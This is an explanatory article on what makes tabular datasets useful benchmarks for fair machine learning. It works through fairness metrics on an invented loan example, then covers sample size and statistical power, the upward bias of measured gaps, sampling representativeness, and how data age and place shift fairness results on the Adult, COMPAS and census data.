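# What a dataset needs to be a useful benchmark for fair machine learning

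## What is a fairness benchmark dataset, and what should it provide?

Fair machine learning is a field of computer science that studies how the predictions of statistical models differ between groups of people, and how to reduce those differences. The models usually inform decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan or a court releases a defendant before trial. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on methods for reducing these differences. Researchers test the methods on a fairly small number of public datasets, so the quality of those datasets limits what anyone can learn from the results.

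A benchmark dataset is a shared dataset on which researchers run different methods to compare the results. Most fairness benchmarks are tables, with one row per person and one column per recorded fact. The dataset's creators usually choose what to predict, how to sample the people and how to score the predictions, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) explain in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The rows are split into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, which researchers hold back to check it.

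Critics of commonly used datasets have mainly asked for four things: a realistic sample, recent data, a defined task tied to a real decision, and available sensitive attributes.

### A worked example: twelve loans

Suppose a lender made loans to twelve people and later noted who repaid. The figures here are invented.

| Applicant | Sex | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Repaid? | Model predicts repayment? |
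|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 52 | 9 | yes | yes |
| 2 | man | 41 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | man | 38 | 1 | no | yes |
| 4 | man | 34 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | man | 26 | 7 | yes | no |
| 6 | man | 22 | 2 | no | no |
| 7 | woman | 45 | 8 | yes | yes |
| 8 | woman | 31 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 9 | woman | 28 | 2 | no | no |
| 10 | woman | 24 | 3 | no | no |
| 11 | woman | 21 | 1 | no | no |
| 12 | woman | 19 | 4 | no | no |

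Income and years in the job are features, the facts a model uses to make its prediction. Repayment is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Sex is the sensitive attribute, a recorded characteristic by which researchers group people to measure fairness. (Many papers write "protected attribute", a term best kept for characteristics that a law protects.) The last column gives the predictions of a crude model, which predicts repayment for anyone with an income of at least 30 thousand. Repayment is the positive label, and a prediction of repayment is a positive prediction, which would get the applicant a loan.

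The standard measures follow from counting rows.

| Quantity | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a positive label | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share given a positive prediction | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| True positive rate: share of repayers predicted to repay | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| False positive rate: share of defaulters predicted to repay | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 0.50 |

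The gap in the second row, 0.33, is the demographic parity difference, and the gap in the third, 0.25, is the true positive rate gap. *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps in the last two rows, here 0.50.

The model would give loans to men twice as often as to women, but among people who do repay, it would approve every woman and reject one man in four. Which measure matters more depends partly on how much one trusts the label. Demographic parity ignores the label, and Fairlearn suggests it for data known to contain biases. Equalized odds relies on the label being a good record of what happened.

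Definitions also vary between papers, which changes the results. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add the true and false positive rate gaps together, which gives 0.75 out of a possible 2 for the same twelve people. The results also depend on which outcome is labelled positive. Barocas and colleagues, in the chapter *Classification*, warn that work on loan default commonly treats the bad outcome as the positive one. If default were the positive label here, the true positive rate gap would rise from 0.25 to 0.50 with the same predictions.

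The base rates deserve more attention than they usually get, because they restrict what any method can achieve. Write b for a group's base rate, t for its true positive rate and f for its false positive rate. The share of the group with a positive prediction is then

b × t + (1 − b) × f.

If a method makes t and f equal for men and women, the shares of each group approved still differ by (t − f) multiplied by the difference in base rates. With base rates of 0.67 and 0.33, that product is zero only when t equals f, and such a model is useless because it approves defaulters as often as repayers. So no useful model can bring both the demographic parity difference and the equalized odds difference to zero on this table. *Classification* gives the general proof. Because the base rates come with the dataset, choosing a dataset settles part of the result before anyone runs a method.

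### What a fairness intervention changes

A fairness intervention is a method that reduces a measured gap between groups. Hort and colleagues sort these methods by when they act, and the loan table can illustrate each kind.

Pre-processing methods change the data before training. The model above does not use sex as a feature, but the men's incomes average 35.5 thousand and the women's 28 thousand, so a rule based on income still partly separates applicants by sex. A pre-processing method might replace each income with its rank among applicants of the same sex, so that the income feature no longer carries information about sex. In-processing methods leave the data unchanged and add a condition to the learning procedure. For example, the model might have to fit the labels as well as it can while keeping the demographic parity difference below 0.05. *Classification* notes that this approach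 can give the most accurate model for a given level of fairness, but requires access to the raw data and the training code.

Post-processing methods adjust a model's outputs after training. Suppose the lender keeps the threshold of 30 thousand for men and lowers it to 24 thousand for women. Applicants 9 and 10 now receive positive predictions, so four of six people in each group would get a loan. The demographic parity difference falls from 0.33 to 0, and the equalized odds difference falls from 0.50 to 0.25. However, both applicants default, so the number of correct predictions drops from ten to eight. Post-processing works with any trained model, even one whose inner workings are unknown. The common objection is that it openly holds different groups to different thresholds.

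All of these need the sensitive attribute at some point, if only to check whether the gap has shrunk. Without the sex column, one could compute only the overall rates in the second table.

### Comparing methods and learning about lending

The Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets dominate this kind of testing. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022), Adult holds answers to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. COMPAS describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk assessment tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict whether police arrest them again within two years. German Credit covers 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975, with a label for whether the borrower paid every instalment on time.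 *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German Credit and 30 that used COMPAS, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) still uses Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset as "well-established benchmarks".

Researchers may want to use such data to compare methods, for instance to test whether intervention A shrinks the gap more than intervention B at the same accuracy. They may also want to learn about a domain, for instance whether lenders could use intervention A to treat women more fairly. A dataset may be good enough for comparing the interventions but nearly useless for learning about lending.

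Barocas and colleagues make the case for the first use. Real data show that the researcher did not invent an example to suit the method, and a well-known dataset guards against the suspicion of cherry-picking. They also cite an experiment in which Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar rebuilt the test sets of two famous image classification benchmarks by the original procedure. Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, equivalent to about five years of progress, but models that had done well on the old set also did well on the new one. This supports using benchmarks to compare methods, though the experiment measured only accuracy on images, and rankings of fairness interventions may not be as stable.

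The second use requires much more of the data. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that results on COMPAS support almost no claims about real courts. The label uses arrests as a proxy for offences, which nobody observes directly, and arrests depend on where police patrol. A judge may also ignore even a perfectly fair score, and some studies suggest that judges depart from the scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A static table of past cases does not include the judge's response to a score. Fabris and colleagues similarly advise scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They see the basic merit of these datasets as being that they come from human processes, include sensitive attributes and have unequal base rates.

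Some researchers separate the two uses. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports results on COMPAS only so that readers can compare its method with an earlier one, and states that it does not contribute to criminal justice.

The separation is incomplete because faulty data can also spoil a comparison of methods. Bao and colleagues note that errors in the COMPAS label probably differ by race. For example, suppose applicants 9 and 10 in the loan table had repaid, but a clerk had recorded them as defaulters. The actual true positive rate for women would then be 2/4, or 0.50, instead of the recorded 1.00. The gap would still be 0.25, but it would disadvantage women instead of men, so a method that reduced the recorded gap would make the real one worse.

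### The list in *Turning the Tables*

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal et al., 2022) gives one of the more explicit accounts of what a good fairness benchmark should offer, as part of its case for the synthetic bank fraud data it introduces. It says that any benchmark should represent the distribution and dynamics of a target population and be useful for training models on a given task. A fairness benchmark should also come from a high-impact domain, such as criminal justice, hiring or financial services, where decisions have substantial consequences for the people concerned. The paper favours data from a real setting, especially one that already uses machine learning, because researchers can then compare a new method with the decision policy it would replace. It also briefly lists protected attributes, privacy, representation, scale and recency as considerations.

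Jesus and colleagues find that existing datasets fall short. They first criticize the three most popular, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They then write of twelve less widely used datasets in the survey by Le Quy and colleagues that "none of them fulfill all the desiderata", or desired properties. Their examples of faults are small and unrealistic samples, old data and the lack of a specific task, which fail the first three of the four requirements. They apply the fourth a little earlier, when they set aside a public dataset on mobile payment fraud because it contains no sensitive attributes.

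In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) drew up a shorter list to search for a European replacement, and found a single candidate. They started the list with what the three popular datasets have in common and added their own conditions. The two lists compare with the four requirements as follows.

| Requirement | Jesus and colleagues | Legast and colleagues |
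|---|---|---|
| Realistic sample | Real-world origin, representation, scale | Tabular data about people in Europe; no minimum size |
| Recent data | Recency | At most 25 years old |
| Defined task tied to a real decision | High-impact domain, real-world origin | A label that is good or bad for the person |
| Available sensitive attributes | Protected attributes | At least one, as in the three popular datasets |
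| Outside the four | Privacy | Open access |

The third row obscures the difference between a label that is plainly good or bad for the person and one that corresponds to a real decision. The first condition is weaker, but the measures mean nothing without it, since a gap in positive predictions is only a grievance if people want the positive prediction. Legast and colleagues count Adult among the datasets that meet this condition, and a high income is certainly good for the person who earns it, but no institution decides anything by guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000.

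Privacy and open access fall outside the four requirements because they govern whether anyone may publish or obtain the data. They also conflict with each other. COMPAS is free to download, and Fabris and colleagues note that its records include obvious identifiers next to race and criminal history, which makes the defendants trivial to identify. Sensitive attributes and fine detail make a dataset more useful for fairness research but also riskier to release.

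The lack of numerical cut-offs is a practical weakness of the list in *Turning the Tables*. Jesus and colleagues do not say how many records amount to sufficient scale, or after how many years data stop being recent. The datasets that Le Quy and colleagues describe range from 118 to 299,285 records, and the list does not specify which of them are large enough. In 2022 Fabris and colleagues described COMPAS as recent, but a researcher who uses it in 2026 is working with defendants scored twelve or thirteen years ago. The 25-year limit of Legast and colleagues would, on age alone, admit the same records until 2038.

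## How large must the sample be, and what makes it realistic?

The precision of a true positive rate gap depends mostly on how many people in the smallest group have a positive label, since only positive cases count towards the rate. A large dataset can still contain few such people.

### Counting the relevant cases

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, as German Credit does, and a researcher holds out 30% for testing. If 20% of the people belong to a minority and 70% of each group have a positive label, the 300 test rows include 60 minority members, 42 of them positive cases, and the majority has 168 positive cases. Suppose also that the model's true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, so the true gap between them is zero.

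Another random sample of people would give slightly different rates. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a true positive rate gap it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ),

where p₁ and p₀ are the true positive rates of the two groups, and n₁ and n₀ are their numbers of positive test cases. In the example it comes to √(0.16/42 + 0.16/168), or 0.069. About 95% of samples give a measured gap within 1.96 standard errors of the real one, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 13.5 percentage points. Roughly one time in seven, the researcher would measure a gap of 10 points or more in a model that has none.

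The interval narrows only with the square root of the sample size.

| Rows in the dataset | Minority positive cases in the test set | Majority positive cases in the test set | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 | 168 | ±13.5 |
| 10,000 | 420 | 1,680 | ±4.3 |
| 100,000 | 4,200 | 16,800 | ±1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 42,000 | 168,000 | ±0.4 |

Adding people from the majority hardly narrows the interval. Even with an unlimited number of them, the 42 minority cases would leave it at ±12.1 points. Doubling the minority cases to 84 narrows it more, to ±10.5 points.

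False positive rates depend on the number of negative cases in the same way. The 1,000-row example has only 18 minority members with a negative label in the test set, so if the false positive rate is 0.4 in both groups, the interval for the difference between them is about ±25 percentage points. A shortage of either label therefore makes the equalized odds difference unreliable. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) takes the number of positive cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size for this measure, which is right when positives are the scarcer label. For demographic parity, which needs no labels, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes judging sample size by the minimum number of people from each group.

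In real data, large totals shrink quickly when divided by group and outcome. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contain fewer than 300 positive cases. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* considers a random sample of 511 patients, the minimum that a standard planning tool recommends for a model of acute kidney injury. It contains about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, only some of whom have the condition. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates by race on a diabetes dataset with 43 readmitted hospital encounters in one group and 31 in the other. These encounters come from 38 and 24 patients, respectively. Repeat visits by one patient are probably similar, so they provide less information than visits by the same number of different patients.

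*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) measures the resulting instability by drawing 10,000 subsamples of 1,000 rows from each of eight real datasets and recomputing the fairness measures on each subsample. It does this both with a new classifier for every subsample and with a single fixed classifier, to separate the effect of training from the effect of who is in the test data. The measures vary widely between subsamples, especially on a dataset about home equity credit.

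### How many cases does it take to detect a gap?

The power of a statistical test is its probability of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a gap where there is none. For two groups with equal numbers of positive cases, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / d²,

where d is the size of the gap. For a 5-point gap between rates near 0.8, this gives about 1,000 positive cases in each group. Halving the gap to 2.5 points would quadruple the requirement.

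The unequal groups in the earlier example would need about 630 positive cases from the minority and 2,500 from the majority. If 70% of labels are positive and 30% of the data is held out, the dataset needs about 15,000 rows. If only 10% of labels were positive, it would need about 105,000.

Common fairness datasets are often smaller than this. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) use test sets of 334 rows for German Credit and 2,056 for COMPAS, neither of which could contain 1,000 positive cases in each of two groups. They also find that estimating a 5-point gap to within one point, 95% of the time, takes at least 96,000 labelled records when 20% of people belong to the minority and 20% have a positive label. When they repeatedly drew samples of 50 to 200 labelled records from four real datasets, many estimates were two or three times the real gap. A fairly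 large share had the wrong sign, making the wrong group appear disadvantaged.

A comparison between two fairness interventions can be more precise than the estimate of either one's gap between groups. If both are evaluated on the same test set, unusual individuals affect both results, and part of the error cancels. How much cancels depends on how often the two models disagree, so a researcher should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the interventions as well as for each gap.

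*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives sample size formulas for several fairness measures and shows how to divide a sample between groups. The best division is in proportion to each group's standard deviation on the measure, which often means nearly equal numbers. In the paper's example, an income model has a true positive rate of 0.79 for white people and 0.68 for Black people. Detecting that 11-point gap takes 1,379 people under the best division, while detecting the model's 9-point demographic parity difference takes only 855, even though the gap is smaller. Black people make up 7% of the example's data, and a simple random sample with that composition would need to be about four times as large as one with the best division, assuming the two groups have similar standard deviations.

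These calculations are for detecting a gap. Failing to detect one is weak evidence of fairness, because a small enough dataset will hide almost any disparity. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, therefore propose equivalence testing, in which researchers state how much difference they would accept and then must show that the real difference lies within that margin. Their example margin is a ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 between the two groups' rates. With a quarter of patients in the disadvantaged group, 80% power for the true positive rate requires the following sample sizes.

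| Share of patients with the condition | Patients needed | Patients with the condition among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,700 | 307 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 310 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 300 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 |

The last column is the product of the other two. The total rises fiftyfold as the condition becomes rarer, but the test needs about 300 positive cases throughout. That number is enough only because the margin is wide, so that a group with a rate of 0.60 would count as equivalent to one with 0.75. By a similar calculation, showing that two equal groups with rates of 0.8 differ by less than 5 points would take about 1,100 positive cases in each.

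Medical studies often lack the data for such tests. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products and found that only 77 reported both the size of demographic subgroups and the product's performance on them. They judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare the sexes. They also calculated that if a product detects 84% of cases overall and women make up 47% of the patients, its detection rate for women could be as low as 66%.

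### Why measured gaps tend to be too large

Many sensitive attributes divide people into more than two groups, and researchers often summarize the results as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. If the 210 positive test cases from the 1,000-row example are divided equally among five groups, each group has 42. If every group's true rate is again 0.8, each measured rate has a standard error of 6.2 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the five measured rates is then 2.33 standard errors, or about 14 points, even though the model performs identically for all five groups.

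This happens because the highest measured rate tends to be too high by chance, and the lowest too low. The bias grows with the number of groups, and ten groups with 42 positive cases each would have an expected range of about 19 points. Even two groups produce some bias if the researcher ignores the sign of the gap. With 42 positive cases in each, the average absolute gap would be 7 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which Fairlearn uses. They also showed that the expected measured variance of rates across groups equals the true variance plus the groups' average squared standard error. Subtracting an estimate of this average removes the bias from the variance.

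Bootstrapping, a common way to obtain intervals, biases the results upwards again. It draws many new samples from the existing data and recomputes the measure on each, which adds a second layer of sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally sized groups with identical true performance, so the correct variance between groups was zero. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero in 1,000 trials, and correcting for only one layer of noise did not help. Intervals corrected for both layers contained zero in 99.7% of trials.

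The correction changes a conclusion on Adult. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. American Indian and Eskimo people made up only 0.9% of the test set, and the oldest age group only 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals suggested clear disparities by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero, so the test set could not show whether the model was fair.

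The bias also affects comparisons between datasets. A dataset that records race in ten categories tends to show a larger maximum gap than one that records it in two, even if the models are equally fair, and merging small categories can shrink the gap without changing any prediction. Reporting the number of cases in each group would help readers notice this. *Fairmetrics* (2025) notes that existing fairness software gives point estimates without uncertainty, and provides bootstrap intervals in an R package. These intervals are useful for a signed gap between two chosen groups, but the same bias affects them when they are applied to the maximum gap over many groups.

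### What to do about very small groups

Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect discrimination, even if every member is rejected. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a model rejects 90% of the population, rejecting everyone in a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. At that rate, chance alone would produce 35 rejections in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 35), and 2.5% is the usual cut-off for each direction of a two-sided test at the 5% level.

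They also ran 20 random splits of COMPAS into training and test sets. For one small group, a fixed limit of 0.1 on the demographic parity difference would have signalled unfairness in about half the splits. Their own test, which adjusts to the size of the group, found no significant violation in any split. This consistency is welcome, but it partly reflects the test's low power to detect violations in such a small group.

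Studies often leave out groups below some minimum size. *Same Model, Different People* requires at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases before it compares error rates, and Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, uses a minimum group size as a check. This removes the least meaningful estimates, but 30 cases are far too few for a precise comparison. If two groups each have 30 positive cases and a true positive rate of 0.8, the 95% interval for the difference between their measured rates is about ±20 percentage points.

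Leaving groups out is also morally troubling, because the excluded people may be the ones most at risk. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that combining six attributes, including ethnicity and nationality, can produce 2,592 groups. They criticize an earlier proposal that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. If the product can be as high as 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. The rule also discourages data collection, because adding members of a badly served group makes a model look less fair.

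Their alternative is to require adequate performance for every group and to decide who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes the opposite. Suppose the required true positive rate is 0.7 and a group has 42 positive cases. Under their formulas, the optimist rejects the model only if it identifies 24 or fewer of them, while the pessimist accepts it only if it identifies 34 or more. If it identifies between 25 and 33, the verdict depends on the starting presumption. The pessimist's rule seems safer for a high-stakes decision, though it would reject many models only because the dataset is small.

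When labels are expensive, unlabelled records can partly make up for a small labelled sample. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use a small labelled sample to estimate the missing labels of a much larger one, and cut the variance of their fairness estimates by about half in two medical audits. A reduction of that size would narrow an interval of ±13.5 points to about ±9.6, roughly as much as doubling the labelled sample would. Ji and colleagues had earlier proposed a different method for the same purpose, but Gao and Gronsbell criticize it because it can give precise but wrong answers when its assumptions fail. Gao and Gronsbell's own method assumes that the labelled records are a random subset of all records. That would not hold for a lender, which learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved.

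### Who is in the sample?

All the intervals above assume random sampling from the population of interest. If the sampling is skewed, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Suppose a model's true positive rate for minority applicants is 0.9 in cities and 0.7 in the countryside, and that half of the creditworthy minority applicants live in each. The overall rate is 0.8. A dataset that draws 90% of these applicants from cities would give 0.88, and the 8-point error would remain at a million rows, where the calculated interval is ±0.4 points.

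Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population, typically everyone the model will judge, before calculating any sample size. For a lending model, this could be all loan applicants in the lender's area. If random sampling from that population is impossible, they recommend stating the conclusions only for the population actually sampled. Non-response and missing records can skew even a randomly selected sample.

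Census data do well on this point. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the Census Bureau's methods with the ad hoc collection behind some well-known machine learning datasets. Its new prediction tasks use the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year and is mandatory under federal law. However, each task applies its own filters. The income task keeps only people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and earned at least $100, so it represents people with some paid work rather than all adults.

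Researchers can also make a sample less representative when they process the data. Adult includes a weight for each person, which the Census Bureau calculated to make the sample representative of the US population. Lum and colleagues drop the weights, following earlier research. Unweighted results describe the people in the file, who may differ as a group from the US population.

Oversampling a minority group makes estimates of its error rates more precise but makes the sample less representative. The estimates for each group remain unbiased if selection within the group is random. Figures for the whole population, such as overall accuracy, will be distorted unless the researcher weights the groups by their real shares. A dataset's documentation therefore needs to state any oversampling and supply the weights.

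Class imbalance, in which one label is much more common than the other, can also make results hard to interpret. The $50,000 threshold in Adult was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Ding and colleagues report that a standard model is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. The higher accuracy for these two groups partly reflects how few of their members earned more than $50,000. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 88% of the time for Black people. Ding and colleagues also found that high income thresholds left so few positive cases that the intervals for the true positive rate gap were very wide, which made interventions hard to compare.

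Discarding negative cases until the labels balance changes the base rates, which makes the benchmark less like the real problem. If the real outcome is rare, a realistic dataset should keep it rare and include more rows.

A nationally representative sample may still not represent the place where a model is used. When Ding and colleagues trained income models on one US state and tested them on others, accuracy and demographic parity changed unpredictably, and a model adjusted to satisfy parity in one state could violate it in another. Researchers can check for this mismatch by comparing the dataset's group shares, base rates and main features with those of the people the model would be used on.

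### Why more data did not close the gap

A larger and more recent dataset may not lead to fairer models. Ding and colleagues trained gradient boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. They used a reconstruction of Adult from 1994 and a 2018 survey dataset with about 32 times as many rows.

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
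| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| True positive rate gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

Their explanation is that social inequality persists in the data. Base rates differ between the groups, and nobody can predict income perfectly from the recorded features. Under those conditions, a calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies in each group, cannot also have equal error rates across groups.

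An invented example shows how a gap in true positive rates between groups can persist however many rows a dataset has. Suppose the features sort people into two types, one with an 80% chance of a high income and one with a 20% chance, and a model estimates these chances exactly. It predicts a high income only for the first type. In group A, half the people are of the first type, so 50% of the group have high incomes and the model identifies 40 of every 50, a true positive rate of 0.8. In group B, only a fifth are of the first type, so 32% have high incomes and the model identifies 16 of every 32, a rate of 0.5. More rows would not close this 30-point gap, because the model's estimates are already as good as these features allow.

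Ding and colleagues contrast tasks such as predicting income with image recognition, where the picture usually contains the correct answer and better data can push errors towards zero for everyone. They cite IBM's report that its face analysis errors for darker-skinned women fell tenfold after it collected more diverse images and retrained its model. When predicting income, credit or rearrest, some errors will remain, and developers have to decide how to distribute them across groups.

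The comparison between 1994 and 2018 does not isolate the effect of size. The two datasets come from different surveys with different features, and the $50,000 threshold is easier to reach in the later one, where about 37% of people exceed it. The 3.3-point rise may also be noise, so the figures do not show that the disparity grew. Elsewhere in the paper, the test set for the 1994 data has 13,755 rows. If a tenth of those describe Black people, and 12% of them have high incomes, the true positive rate for Black people is based on about 165 cases and the interval for the gap is roughly ±8 points. The 2018 estimate is much more precise because it uses 1.6 million rows, so sampling error can explain very little of the 14.8-point gap.

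## Does it matter how old the data are?

The income data from 1994 and 2018 both produced a true positive rate gap of more than 11 points, but a dataset's age can still make it a less useful benchmark in ways that this gap would not reveal.

### How a dataset goes out of date

Recorded values can lose their meaning over time. An income of $50,000, the threshold in Adult, was fairly high in 1994 but is much more ordinary today. Racial categories also change. Fabris and colleagues point out that Adult uses the outdated class "Asian Pacific Islander", and that COMPAS has no category for Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders. Researchers can update an old income threshold if the exact amounts survive, as Ding and colleagues did by rebuilding Adult from census records, but splitting a merged racial category requires going back to the original forms or the people themselves.

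The people and institutions behind the data also change. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives the example of Washington State's Offender Accountability Act, which introduced a new tool for predicting reoffending. Reoffending rates changed noticeably after the act took effect, and the older data behind the tool were a poor basis for predicting them.

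Reuse can also make a benchmark less reliable. Among 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021, Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit. Researchers adjust their methods until they work well on the usual datasets, and the methods may come to fit the quirks of those particular rows. Language models may also have memorised old public datasets. The rebuilt image benchmarks offer some reassurance, since the ranking of models held up after years of reuse, but their test sets were much larger than the 300 or so test rows of German Credit. This damage depends on how often people use a dataset rather than on its age, so it could affect a popular new dataset sooner than an obscure old one.

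### Which changes affect which measures?

Suppose a lender keeps using the same model while the economy improves. More applicants now repay, but within each group, the application data of repayers and defaulters follow the same distributions as before. The model's true and false positive rates then stay the same within each group, so the equalized odds difference does too, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves. The demographic parity difference can change, because each group's share of positive predictions changes by the change in its repayment rate multiplied by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

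For example, let t be 0.8 and f be 0.2 for both men and women. With base rates of 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, the model gives positive predictions to 50% of men and 44% of women, a difference of 6 points. If only the men's base rate rises, to 0.6, the difference doubles to 12 points. If both base rates rise by 0.1, the difference stays at 6 points. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) use this relationship to derive an upper limit on how far demographic parity can worsen. The limit is looser for more accurate models, because t − f is larger for them.

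Inflation, by contrast, can push someone's income over $50,000 while their age, occupation and education stay the same. An unchanged model would make the same predictions as before and so have the same demographic parity difference, but some of those predictions would now be wrong.

| What changes after training | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates change, but positive and negative cases each look the same as before | Can change | Stays the same |
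| People's features stay the same, but their outcomes change | Stays the same | Can change |

Real changes usually mix the two, and then both measures can move.

### Time and place in the census data

The best-known evidence on data age comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained gradient boosted decision trees to predict income from US-wide survey data for 2014 and tested them on data from each year from 2014 to 2018. They also tested three fairness interventions aimed at demographic parity, one pre-processing, one in-processing and one post-processing. Accuracy fell slightly over time in every case, but the demographic parity difference stayed nearly constant, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still satisfied it in 2018.

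They repeated the experiment with interventions aimed at equal true positive rates, and the gap in those rates also stayed nearly constant. The demographic parity result alone would be weak evidence, because a fixed model's demographic parity difference depends only on people's features, which change slowly across a whole country. Demographic parity was also stable on four other tasks, on public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time, although accuracy fell on most of them.

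The table compares these results with those of the geographic experiment across states.

| | Across time | Across place |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whole US, 2014 | One state |
| Test data | Whole US, each year from 2014 to 2018 | The same state and 49 others |
| Accuracy | Fell slightly | Varied widely, in either direction |
| Demographic parity difference | Nearly constant | Varied widely, in either direction |
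| After an intervention | Parity persisted | Parity could fail in another state |

The interventions in the last row differ somewhat because the geographic experiment used only post-processing. Its results were just as unpredictable for the true positive rate gap and for the four other tasks.

Over these five survey years, place mattered more than time for fairness gaps. Other work on the same survey found a similar pattern. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) found that the distance between datasets from different years, from 2015 to 2021, was smaller than the distance between datasets from different places. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the health insurance task dropped by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, but by 16.5 points between Nebraska and Louisiana. They chose those two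 states to illustrate a strong shift, so a typical pair would probably differ less.

A likely reason is that states differ greatly in their racial make-up. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) notes that racial groups are spread much less evenly across the states than gender and age are. Some of the variation may also be noise. If a state's test set included only 100 Black people and the model predicted a high income for 30% of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share alone would be about ±9 percentage points.

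The comparison between time and place is also somewhat uneven, because the temporal experiment pools the whole country while the geographic experiment compares individual states. In the pooled data, a gap that widens in Ohio can cancel out one that narrows in Texas. Chen and colleagues avoided this by training income models on single states in 2014 and testing them on the same states in 2018. They grouped people by sex instead of race, and found that demographic parity could worsen as accuracy fell. National results can therefore stay stable while results in particular states change more.

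A four-year-old sample of the population a benchmark is meant to represent may be more useful than a new sample of a different population.

### Longer periods, other domains and the pandemic

In the census result, training and testing are at most four years apart. A gap that grew by 0.2 points a year would grow by 0.8 points in four years and 6 points in thirty. The four-year change could easily go unnoticed next to the 18-point gap between white and Black people that Ding and colleagues report for an unadjusted national model. Gaps may also change suddenly, when a law passes or a recession begins. Even within the same survey, Le Quy and colleagues found larger differences between the sexes in the share earning over $50,000 in 2019 than in 2011.

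Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, provide the strongest counter-evidence, using data from 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, false positive rates rose faster among Black patients than among white patients. Racial gaps in the readmission model stayed stable even as its overall performance declined.

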